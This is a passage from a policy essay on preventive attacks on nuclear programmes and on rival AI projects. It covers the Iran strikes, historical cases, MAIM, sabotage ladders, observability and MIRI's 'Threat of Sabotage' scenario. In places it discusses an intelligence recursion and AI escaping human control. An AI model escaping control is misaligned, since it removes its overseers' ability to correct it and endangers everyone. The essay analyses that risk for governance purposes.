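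An attack can interrupt inspections, as happened at one of the missing facilities. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that morning. In its November 2026 report, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

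Iran also seems to be building underground. Hindustan Times' *Construction of new underground facility underway near Iran's Isfahan, satellite images show* reports that work began in December 2025 and has gone unusually fast, according to the American institute that studied the pictures. The planned security fence would enclose about 5,000 hectares. The satellite pictures show a tunnel entrance, but not what Iran will put inside. The Washington Institute, another American think tank, had expected Iran to keep some of its capability after any attack and to try to rebuild the rest.

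In the bargaining model, states are more likely to fight when they disagree about their strength. A strike may therefore remove one cause of war by slowing a rival's growth, but add to another by making it harder to tell how strong the rival is. Trump's remarks about Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified underground site near Natanz, illustrate the problem. In July 2026 he said that Iran might have moved enrichment equipment there, though he had no record of it, and that the United States would probably hit the area soon. *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume* (Rai, 2026) reports that in late November he said the United States had seen no real activity there but would "absolutely" hit it if strikes resumed.

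This matters for proposals to restrain AI through mutual threats of sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that such an arrangement would be stable only if governments could observe one another's projects.

It is too early to know whether the strikes made an Iranian bomb more or less likely. Eisenstadt (2025), in *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, sees arguments for either outcome. Iranians who want a bomb can say that only a bomb would have protected the country. Those who would rather stay just short of one can answer that Israeli spies would discover an attempt to build it, leading to another attack. The second argument depends on Iran remaining easy to spy on and bomb.

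Iran had for years had what researchers call nuclear latency, which is some of the capacity to build nuclear weapons. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) treats latency as a spectrum, from uranium mines and a research reactor at the bottom to large enrichment plants at the top. In the model, a country near the top makes its rivals afraid of the future but cannot yet do great harm to an attacker. Iran was near the top in June 2025, and its latency did not prevent the bombing.

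### When governments consider an attack

Most countries with nuclear ambitions have never been bombed. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of another that had no nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if the two had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies differed widely.

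These findings suggest that governments react to which country is getting stronger as well as how fast. Israel bombed Iraq, which had fought against it in 1948 and 1973. Algeria may also have wanted a bomb and was on bad terms with Israel, but Israel did not attack it, partly because the two had never fought a major war. It is hard to imagine the United States bombing British nuclear facilities in the early 1950s. In Fuhrmann's chapter, every country without nuclear weapons that was attacked was undemocratic, although democracies such as Australia, France and India had also considered building a bomb or built one.

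Other researchers reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical analysis with the original data and code. They got the same estimate for the effect of earlier violent conflict, 2.845 on a scale where zero means no effect. The standard error is 1.006, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. Earlier conflict therefore seems to matter, but attacks are too rare to estimate precisely how much. The rerun checked only the calculations, not whether Fuhrmann and Kreps had found the right cases and classified them correctly.

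Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter states from attacking, and worries about international condemnation did not seem to either. This is surprising because governments that held back have often given these reasons. Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Pakistan, and American officials thought war with China or North Korea would be too damaging.

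One reason may be that the study counts serious plans as well as attacks, so a government that draws up a plan and then drops it out of fear still counts as having considered an attack. Politicians may also cite cost to justify a decision they made for other reasons. The data cover only targets without nuclear weapons, so they cannot show whether the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attacks.

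Whitlark's *All Options on the Table* traces decisions about preventive attacks to the beliefs of individual leaders. The bargaining model can include this, because p1, p2 and c are in practice a leader's guesses. Two presidents with the same intelligence reports could estimate these values differently and come to opposite conclusions about whether to attack.

### Plans that nobody carried out

Governments have often gone a long way towards an attack and stopped. The table gives the main cases in Fuhrmann's chapter.

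| Who considered attacking | Target | When | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some in the American elite | Soviet Union | 1950s | Yes | No attack |
| United States | China | Early 1960s | No | China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Soviet Union | China | 1969 | Yes | No attack |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | No | The United States declined to help |
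| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | No | India called off an approved raid at the last minute |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | No | A temporary deal, then tests from 2006 |

The Soviet case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that a coming shift in power makes war almost inevitable. From 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It did not attack, even though its advantage was bound to shrink and it had every reason to care about the future. Some prominent Americans called for preventive strikes in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union already had a bomb, but the government did not take their advice.

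The formula is consistent with this if war would have done enough harm. The Soviet Union had a huge army close to western Europe, so even a war that America won could have been disastrous for its allies. But one can explain almost any peaceful outcome after the fact by assuming that war would have been harmful enough. The leaders may also have thought that starting such a war was wrong, whatever it achieved.

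China was much weaker than the Soviet Union, and President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. His government considered sending saboteurs from Taiwan to destroy China's main nuclear plants, and even using small nuclear weapons against them. American officials decided against an attack, in part because they expected the military consequences to be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

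The outcome was much better than one would expect from the model. China and the United States have not fought a war since, and they later became major trading partners. The formula assumes that a rising state will use its new strength to take all it can, but a state fairly content with its position may not bother. Goldstein mentions research suggesting that profitable trade makes a rising power less likely to demand new terms. Kennedy could not have known how things would turn out, and a government that expected the worst in 1963 could have started a terrible war to prevent an outcome that proved tolerable.

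William Perry, the American defence secretary, later said of North Korea's nuclear programme that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". The United States instead made a deal with North Korea to limit the programme. The deal held for some years, but North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009.

States attack nuclear programmes when they expect to succeed, so past strikes are weak evidence of what bombing China's programme would have done. Israel bombed Iraq and Syria, and neither got nuclear weapons, whereas nobody bombed China, Pakistan or North Korea, and all three did. Using this contrast to argue for preventive strikes is unfair to diplomacy, because the two groups differed before any bombs fell. Iraq and Syria were easy targets because each had one main facility and was not close to a weapon when Israel struck. Iraq also lost a war in 1991 and then had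 to accept inspectors.

### Targets that already had nuclear weapons

Governments have considered attacking nuclear-armed states, although Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought nuclear weapons make countries more cautious, found preventive strikes on such states "hard to imagine". The Soviet Union seriously considered hitting Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969, five years after China's first test. Libya wanted to attack Israel's Dimona plant in revenge for the Osirak strike, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping.

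The only actual attack of this kind in Fuhrmann's account came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, but they landed nowhere near it. Iraq was already at war with the United States and its allies, who were bombing its own nuclear sites, so it had much less to lose than a government at peace. Still, the attack shows that a country's nuclear weapons don't protect its nuclear facilities against every enemy.

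No nuclear-armed state in Fuhrmann's survey bombed another's nuclear programme. This fits the row of the table in which a cost of 0.55 makes a state hold back, but the evidence is weak. The survey contains only two episodes in which people in one nuclear-armed state considered such a strike on another: the American debate of the 1950s and the crisis of 1969. Even if each episode had a 50% chance of ending in an attack, there was a one in four chance that neither would.

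## Why a nuclear-armed state might try to stop a takeoff

A government that decided not to bomb a rival's nuclear programme could usually count on its own nuclear weapons, or an ally's, to deter the rival later. If a rival's AI could take away that protection, the government would have a much stronger reason to act early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and reach it in these steps:

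1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, whether the rival kept control of it or lost control.
2. The state could see the superintelligence coming.
3. The state could disable the project before it finished.
4. States will therefore sabotage such projects or threaten to, and any state that tries for dominance must expect this.

The third step, about what force can achieve, matters only if a government wants to stop its rival and knows when to act.

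### Acting before the event

Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation to deter a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before the event it fears, because afterwards it might be unable to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, compare this with American efforts to stop Iran from getting a bomb. They add that MAIM can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. A developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even without knowing who would do it.

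*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* puts the difference between the two situations into a formula. Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike. Victory is worth V, the strike costs I to prepare, and π is the probability that it destroys all the rival's weapons. If it fails, retaliation costs D. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the strike is worthwhile only if V is greater than:

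(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 1, D is 100 and the chance of success is 50%, victory would have to be worth more than 102 to justify a strike. If the chance of success is 10%, victory would have to be worth more than 910. Worse retaliation would also make a strike less attractive.

In the same model, fear of catastrophe does not restrain a state that is racing to build AGI. The winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser cannot retaliate, and waiting does not make a global catastrophe less likely. The threat of sabotage could restrain states somewhat, because a state that expects to lose its project before finishing has less to gain from racing. But the model assumes that the winner would dominate everyone else, including countries with nuclear weapons.

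### What a state would lose

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that a state might gain from an AI it controls. With "subnuclear dominance", it could defeat its rivals in any conflict short of nuclear war. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise their nuclear weapons and dictate terms to them. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, first examines the premise that China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to end either Communist Party rule or China's position as a great power.

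Hendrycks and Khoja point out that an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. This is an example of the commitment problem in the bargaining model.

The rival might also lose control of its AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research needed to build the next generation of AIs. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working together, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Multiplying those numbers gives the equivalent of a million researchers, but even if the copies made progress only ten times faster overall, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

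They think people who started a takeoff at full speed would probably lose control of it, and they expect governments in a race to accept far too much risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials who feared losing to a rival might accept a chance of 10% or more that their AI would escape control.

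A government's reason for attacking affects what might persuade it not to:

| What the state fears | Would its nuclear weapons protect it? | What might reassure it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival wins every conflict short of nuclear war | Yes, against conquest | A comparable AI of its own |
| The rival can also neutralise its nuclear weapons | No | A comparable AI of its own, or limits on the rival's |
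| The rival loses control of its AI | No | An end to the project, or proof that it is safe |

A state that fears domination by a rival might be content to build its own AI if it could keep up. But if it fears an uncontrolled AI, it has reason to want all such projects stopped, and should fear its own as much as its rival's. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even the rival's allies would share that fear.

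### Could AI undermine a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear weapons deter an attacker only if enough of them would survive a surprise attack to strike back. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s a country with a large lead in AI might be able to remove a rival's ability to strike back. It would have to find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, hit every silo, prevent the rival from launching on warning, and intercept any missiles that survived. Its leaders would also have to overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks the military tasks are possible but too expensive, and AI could make them affordable by doing most of the engineering.

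In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the defender would have the advantage instead. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale predicts only a tenfold one, which would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile. This would be a big change, but it would not give the AI leader a decisive advantage.

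Pimpale's figures don't easily support even a tenfold reduction in costs. At two American rocket companies, between 31% and 51% of spending goes on production, and the rest on research, sales and administration. If AI did all the non-production work for free, total costs would still be between a third and a half of what they are now. Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too, partly because design and testing account for much of the price of components. For example, a device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. This gap may not be typical of heavier equipment such as rocket bodies.

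James Fearon, who developed the bargaining model, does not expect AGI to end mutual nuclear vulnerability. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nobody could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move weapons at random and keep vital systems off computer networks. He therefore thinks even a country with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

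In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two policy researchers make a similar case, stressing that an attacker has to find every submarine at the same time. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is only about 60%. Even with a 99% chance for each, the attacker has nearly a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one, and according to Pimpale a single submarine can launch hundreds of warheads. The calculation assumes that the chances of finding each submarine are independent. A new sensor that worked equally well against all of them would improve the attacker's odds.

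A country could probably counter such a sensor if it had time, but strategic forces change slowly. The United States began building the first of its Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) puts its completion in 2031 and the retirement of the class late in the century. A document OpenAI published in February 2026 describes a thought experiment in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the science would be about 50 years ahead of what planners had expected by the time these submarines retired. Better science would also help a country hide its submarines, but a country far behind in AI might not have that science.

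Governments may act on fear before anyone knows who is right. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the American general John Shanahan warns that an AI able to locate submarines reliably could weaken a state's confidence that it can retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the likely result, in which nuclear powers put their weapons on higher alert and treat more ambiguous signs as the start of an attack. Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Even if Fearon is right about submarines, a government that doesn't believe him could still attack.

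Pimpale thinks a country that is falling behind can build more nuclear weapons, negotiate, or try to slow its rival's AI. Building more weapons becomes a losing strategy if the rival can counter each one for less than it costs to build. The leader also has little reason to sign a treaty that helps only the country behind. Both problems make sabotage more tempting, but it achieves little once the rival has trained a sufficiently capable AI.

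### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines two assumptions usually made by people who want the United States to race: that the first superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But if both are true, China will see an American project as a threat to its survival and has a reason to attack before it succeeds.

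Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack a US superintelligence project. China might not have realised how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might conceal its progress, which would be hard for a project that needs so much electricity, hardware and staff. Or China might expect to win, but the race would then be so close that the United States could not spare any time for safety.

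Spying leads to a similar problem. Stopping China from stealing the research would protect the American lead but give China more reason to attack. The country with the strongest motive may therefore be a nuclear power too far behind to catch up or copy the research. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia as a country that might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

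Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could decide to build an AI that might kill everyone. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. If China sees American dominance the same way, an American superintelligence would be a certain disaster for China, because it would either escape control or put China at America's mercy. China would then have a reason to try almost anything that might prevent that.

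Few people think foreign domination is as bad as the death of everyone. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union. If the Chinese government expected similar restraint from the United States, it would have less reason to risk a war.

Katzke and Futerman argue only that people who believe superintelligence will bring a decisive advantage should not want a race; they do not claim that the belief is true. A government could want to lead in AI just to make its economy grow and still frighten a rival that expects the leader to dominate. One side could therefore attack even if the other does not share its beliefs.

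They conclude that the countries are in a "trust dilemma", their term for the assurance game in the two-team model. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is worth much more than racing. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to be better than even.

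### Too late or on a false alarm

A state can stop a takeoff only if it notices one in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can. They can count chips and data centres, but they could miss a new algorithm, which may matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost much less to build than leading American models, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

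Arnold also thinks that a breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report it, and that the work is spread over too many laboratories for anyone to watch them all. Spying can also make matters worse, because an agent who checks a rival's progress can steal its research. Both sides would try to hide their work and might spread false information about it.

A government could therefore miss a takeoff or see one that isn't happening. In Arnold's example, China buys large numbers of chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence. Each side also knows that the other might attack by mistake, so it may attack first, even if neither is close to superintelligence.

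False alarms would be common even if governments had fairly good intelligence. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival is about to start a takeoff, and that warning signs appear 80% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it is not. When the signs appear, the chance of a real takeoff is only about 14%, so about six out of seven alarms are false. A government that believed its survival was at stake might still act on a 14% chance, so uncertainty would not necessarily make it more cautious.

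Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly questions the assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. Inspectors would struggle to solve this problem. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, point out that civilian and military AI are often almost identical, so an inspector would need access to a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart.

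Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments would have poor visibility in any race to superintelligence, whether or not they adopt MAIM. They propose treating intelligence recursion as a red line that would justify sabotage. They say that in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond. Governments could also agree on inspections, discuss what they would not tolerate, and use limited sabotage as a warning.

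They do not think red lines have to be precise either. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive enough cyberattack on its infrastructure. The generals have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has tested the threat.

The first reply is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, since governments might attack by mistake without it too. But the reply doesn't rule out such mistakes, and their possibility makes an attack on AI development more likely. The comparison with cyberattacks also has a weakness, because an ambiguous threat works better against something people can see. Everyone would notice if the power failed across the United States, but an intelligence recursion could take place on a company's computers without any outsider knowing.

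A recursion may not have a clear beginning either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think AI coding agents may already have brought about its early stages (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Spies might be able to tell that AIs were doing a lot of a rival's research, but would find it much harder to tell whether the AIs were doing 95% of it or all of it.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because rivals would spend less time guessing about one another. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that fast races lead companies and countries to neglect safety. Speed also leaves less time to check whether an alarm is real. Kreps's argument therefore depends heavily on the race being open, but competitors who fear sabotage have a strong reason to keep their work secret.

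### Do governments believe in superintelligence?

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues suggested a simpler reason why governments might not attack. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. If they think a project is harmless, they will not consider stopping it worth a war with a nuclear-armed country.

Hendrycks and Khoja think security officials already understand the danger. They say many American analysts know the arguments, and we should assume Chinese analysts do too. Intelligence agencies also spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks when much less is at stake. An agency can prepare to sabotage a project that its president does not take seriously, but the president would probably have to approve anything as dangerous as an attack on a nuclear-armed rival's main AI project.

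The American government's statements and actions up to the autumn of 2026 give a mixed picture. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds much like a belief in a decisive advantage, but someone interested only in business could say the same. His administration has used the risk of losing ground to competitors as an argument against regulating AI. Rendall and colleagues also find that it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

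The administration's decisions do not suggest that it expects a takeoff soon. It has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected computing power to decide who would rule the world would be unlikely to sell it to its main competitor. Rendall and colleagues also do not see the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons research. The administration may have had other reasons for these choices, such as helping American companies, but they are hard to reconcile with a fear for national survival.

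China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence either, at least in public. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. Some of them work for technology companies that would benefit from it. This evidence is weaker than that about the United States, because the Chinese government could keep a project secret or worry about an American one without saying so.

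Leaders who do not believe in a takeoff are less likely to attack now, but they could change their minds quickly. Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A government that had ignored the subject until then would have little time to arrange inspections or agree on red lines.

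Rendall and colleagues warn that constant talk of a race could make China feel that it has to join one. If Katzke and Futerman are right, such talk from American politicians and companies would also give China a reason to stop the American project by force.

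## Whether such a state would use force

A government that feared a rival's AI could spy on the project, copy the results or quietly sabotage the work before resorting to bombing a data centre. States have often done such things to one another without going to war. How much further the government would go depends on what an attack could achieve and how the victim might respond.

### From spying to open war

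Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues expect a worried state to begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call physical attacks "likely unnecessary" because quieter methods should be enough.

| Measure | What the attacker hopes for | Can it deny responsibility? | What it risks |
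|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Knowledge of the rival's progress, perhaps a copy of its work | Usually | Tighter security |
| Covert sabotage | Delay | Often | Sabotage in return |
| Open cyberattack | Delay and a clear warning | No | Retaliation, possibly military |
| Physical attack on data centres | A longer delay | No | War |
| Wider hostilities or nuclear threats | The rival gives up the project | No | Nuclear war |

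Other writers expect states to stop sooner. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think that even a cyberattack might be too dangerous, because the victim could answer with nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research institute RAND, Mazarr predicts that leaders will see AI advancing gradually and feel little temptation to use violence.

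Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are less sure where states would stop. They ask whether leaders would destroy data centres, since most sabotage of this kind has happened in wartime. But they rate the risk of war as high if states rely on sabotage to restrain one another. Yudkowsky's TIME article asked governments to accept air strikes, but only to enforce a treaty.

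### Ending a project or delaying it

Hendrycks and Khoja think a capable state could disrupt any leading AI project today. These projects depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to hide, and security at most laboratories is lax. Better protection would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on research.

Mazarr disagrees, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both claims can be true, because interrupting one project at a critical moment is much easier than destroying a country's whole AI industry. But the easier attack achieves less. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its work to another. It may also have copies of its models elsewhere, and its engineers will remember what they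 learned, as Iranian engineers did after the bombing of their enrichment plants.

An attack would probably delay a project rather than end it. A delay can still be valuable to a government that is trying to catch up, but it may not end the rivalry. If the leader is six months ahead and an attack sets it back a year, the attacker gains a six-month lead, and the victim then has the same reason to attack that its rival had.

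Barnett and Scher also worry that an attacker could run out of usable methods as each side repairs the weaknesses its rival has exploited. If a government has four methods that each work once and delay the rival by six months, it can gain two years. That might be long enough to negotiate a treaty, but it would not hold back superintelligence permanently.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim that such a state would use force. They hope MAIM can prevent a dangerous race for some years, until governments have a more reliable, verifiable arrangement. Their case therefore depends on governments using those years to develop one.

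### Why a threat might not stop the rival

MAIM is meant to work mostly through fear of sabotage, so that states rarely have to carry it out. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, doubt that the fear would be strong enough. A state would lose its project by giving in to the threat, and it would lose little more if it carried on and a rival sabotaged the project, so it may as well carry on and hope the project survives.

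Some invented numbers show how strong this objection is. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, having no advanced AI is worth 0, and a project that a rival has wrecked is worth −5 because of the wasted money. If the rival threatens to sabotage all advanced AI, the government should still race unless it thinks the sabotage is more than about 95% likely to succeed.

| What the rival allows | Value of a wrecked project | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
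|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | −5 | 95% |
| Ordinary AI worth 20 | −5 | 76% |
| Ordinary AI worth 20 | −50 | 53% |

The threat works better if a government that holds back gets to keep something. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's advice to aim the threat at especially dangerous steps, above all an intelligence recursion. They add that a government determined to race would have to spend heavily to protect its project, leaving less money for research. But threatening further punishment, as in the last row, also means threatening to start a larger conflict.

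A critic of MAIM, writing online in March 2025, thought no threat would be enough to deter countries from racing. In the critic's model, each country can hold back, race or attack, and the winner of the race gets an infinite reward. Racing is then always better than holding back, and attacking also becomes more attractive than holding back.

This model's conclusion depends entirely on the infinite reward. With a reward that large, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning would justify any sacrifice, and governments do not behave like that. The critic also accepts that superintelligence might kill everyone. If that counted as an infinite loss, no one could use the model to work out which choice was best.

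A milder version of the criticism still holds. If the prize is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the chance of sabotage in the second row has to rise from 76% to more than 97%. Threats are therefore least likely to work on a government that expects superintelligence to give it everything it wants, which is also the government its rivals fear most.

### Whether a nuclear power would take the risk

The leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something "ostensibly harmless". A company training an AI does not threaten anyone's border, and a government may find it hard to explain to the public why stopping it is worth a war.

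Wildeford and Delaney similarly note that people see training an AI as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such attitudes change, and that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. This is plausible, but nuclear deterrence developed over years, and a fast takeoff might not leave time for people to change their minds.

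The victim's likely response is another reason for caution. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If such vague threats work as well as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, this one also protects American AI projects from sabotage, because a Chinese government planning a cyberattack could not be sure how much damage would provoke a nuclear response.

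Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Their choice would depend on how large each risk is. For example, if a government considers domination half as bad as a nuclear war, an attack that lowers the chance of domination from 30% to 20% is worthwhile only if it has less than a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war.

If a takeoff has visibly begun, the same attack might lower the chance of domination from 90% to 50%, and the government could accept up to a 20% chance of nuclear war. These figures are invented, but they show how leaders could sincerely rule out an attack one year and seriously consider it the next. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they compare a visible intelligence explosion to the Cuban missile crisis.

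A war over Taiwan could also badly disrupt AI development, even if neither side started it for that reason. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. If it did, historians might never agree on how much AI had to do with it.

### Attacks by mistake

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worry most that MAIM would make war more likely. Nobody knows what a rival's AI would look like just before the critical moment, so each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". The three writers fear the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

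Mazarr points out that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack. A developer that is close to superintelligence and under threat of sabotage therefore has a reason to hurry and to hide its progress. A rival that expects this has a reason to attack earlier, when it knows less.

A government can make these dangers worse even if, as Hendrycks and Khoja reply, any race to superintelligence carries them. A mistake does more harm under a secret plan to attack a rival's AI than under a secret plan to watch it.

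They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". In their view, a state that disrupts another state's attempt at total dominance is defending itself against an aggressor. This argument will not calm the victim of a mistaken attack, who knows it was not seeking dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose using limited sabotage as a warning, which is hard to do secretly. If a project fails and its engineers blame a fault in their own software, they learn nothing about what the attacker wants. To send a message, the attacker has to make the sabotage obvious, and then it can no longer protect itself by denying involvement.

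The online critic also drew a broader contrast with nuclear weapons: a nuclear strike is unmistakable and retaliation is almost certain, whereas states must judge which AI projects are too dangerous, and sabotage may fail. Hendrycks and Khoja find such comparisons unhelpful because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. They add that nuclear deterrence has survived even though its conditions were often not fully met. Their reply defends MAIM against the charge that it is a bad copy of nuclear deterrence, but it does not show that governments would recognise the right moment to attack.

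### Making attacks pointless

Mazarr thinks that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, and that MAIM reverses this by making early strikes central. He would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI and make its society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

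In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience. They want to discourage conflict by making the AI industry better able to survive an attack, much as both superpowers made their nuclear forces harder to destroy during the Cold War.

Hendrycks and Khoja recommend nearly the opposite. They warn against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because MAIM works only if the projects remain vulnerable. Who is right depends on the speed of the takeoff. If AI advances gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, a country can safely let its rival protect itself. But a rival that could suddenly gain a decisive lead would seem much more threatening behind strong defences.

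Mazarr admits that leaders might act rashly if they believed in a sudden takeoff, even if they were wrong. He thinks neither the American nor the Chinese government believes in one yet. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a long competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

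### MIRI's "Threat of Sabotage"

Barnett and Scher examine a scenario they call "Threat of Sabotage," in which the fear of sabotage keeps AI weak everywhere. Each country avoids the most dangerous work because it expects the others to wreck it, so no signed agreement is needed. They compare this scenario with three others: a coordinated halt, an American government project to win the race, and a continuation of today's light regulation.

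The arrangement lasts only as long as countries can react quickly enough. Barnett and Scher use the term "breakout time" for the time a country would need to advance secretly from the permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. Its rivals have to notice and stop it within that time. If they need three months to notice and one month to act, a breakout time of six months is safe. If better methods shorten the breakout time to three months, the threat no longer works.

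A state might fail to sabotage a rival's AI development in time. Training a leading AI currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which other countries can monitor. Later, a country might need only a small amount of extra training on an existing model, which its rivals could easily miss. Governments are also slow, and may not have prepared any means of sabotage by the time they need them.

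Laboratories also have to keep out terrorists and other private groups, or dangerous AI will spread. But their defences must still be weak enough for foreign governments to see inside and interfere. Any improvement in either side's hackers could upset this balance.

Countries could make the arrangement last longer by letting one another see more of what they are doing. Barnett and Scher mention the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed its members to fly over one another's territory and observe military activity. Countries could also lengthen breakout time by dismantling some data centres, as naval powers destroyed some of their own ships under a 1922 treaty. But if AIs can already do AI research, countries might have to delete those AIs too, and it would be hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

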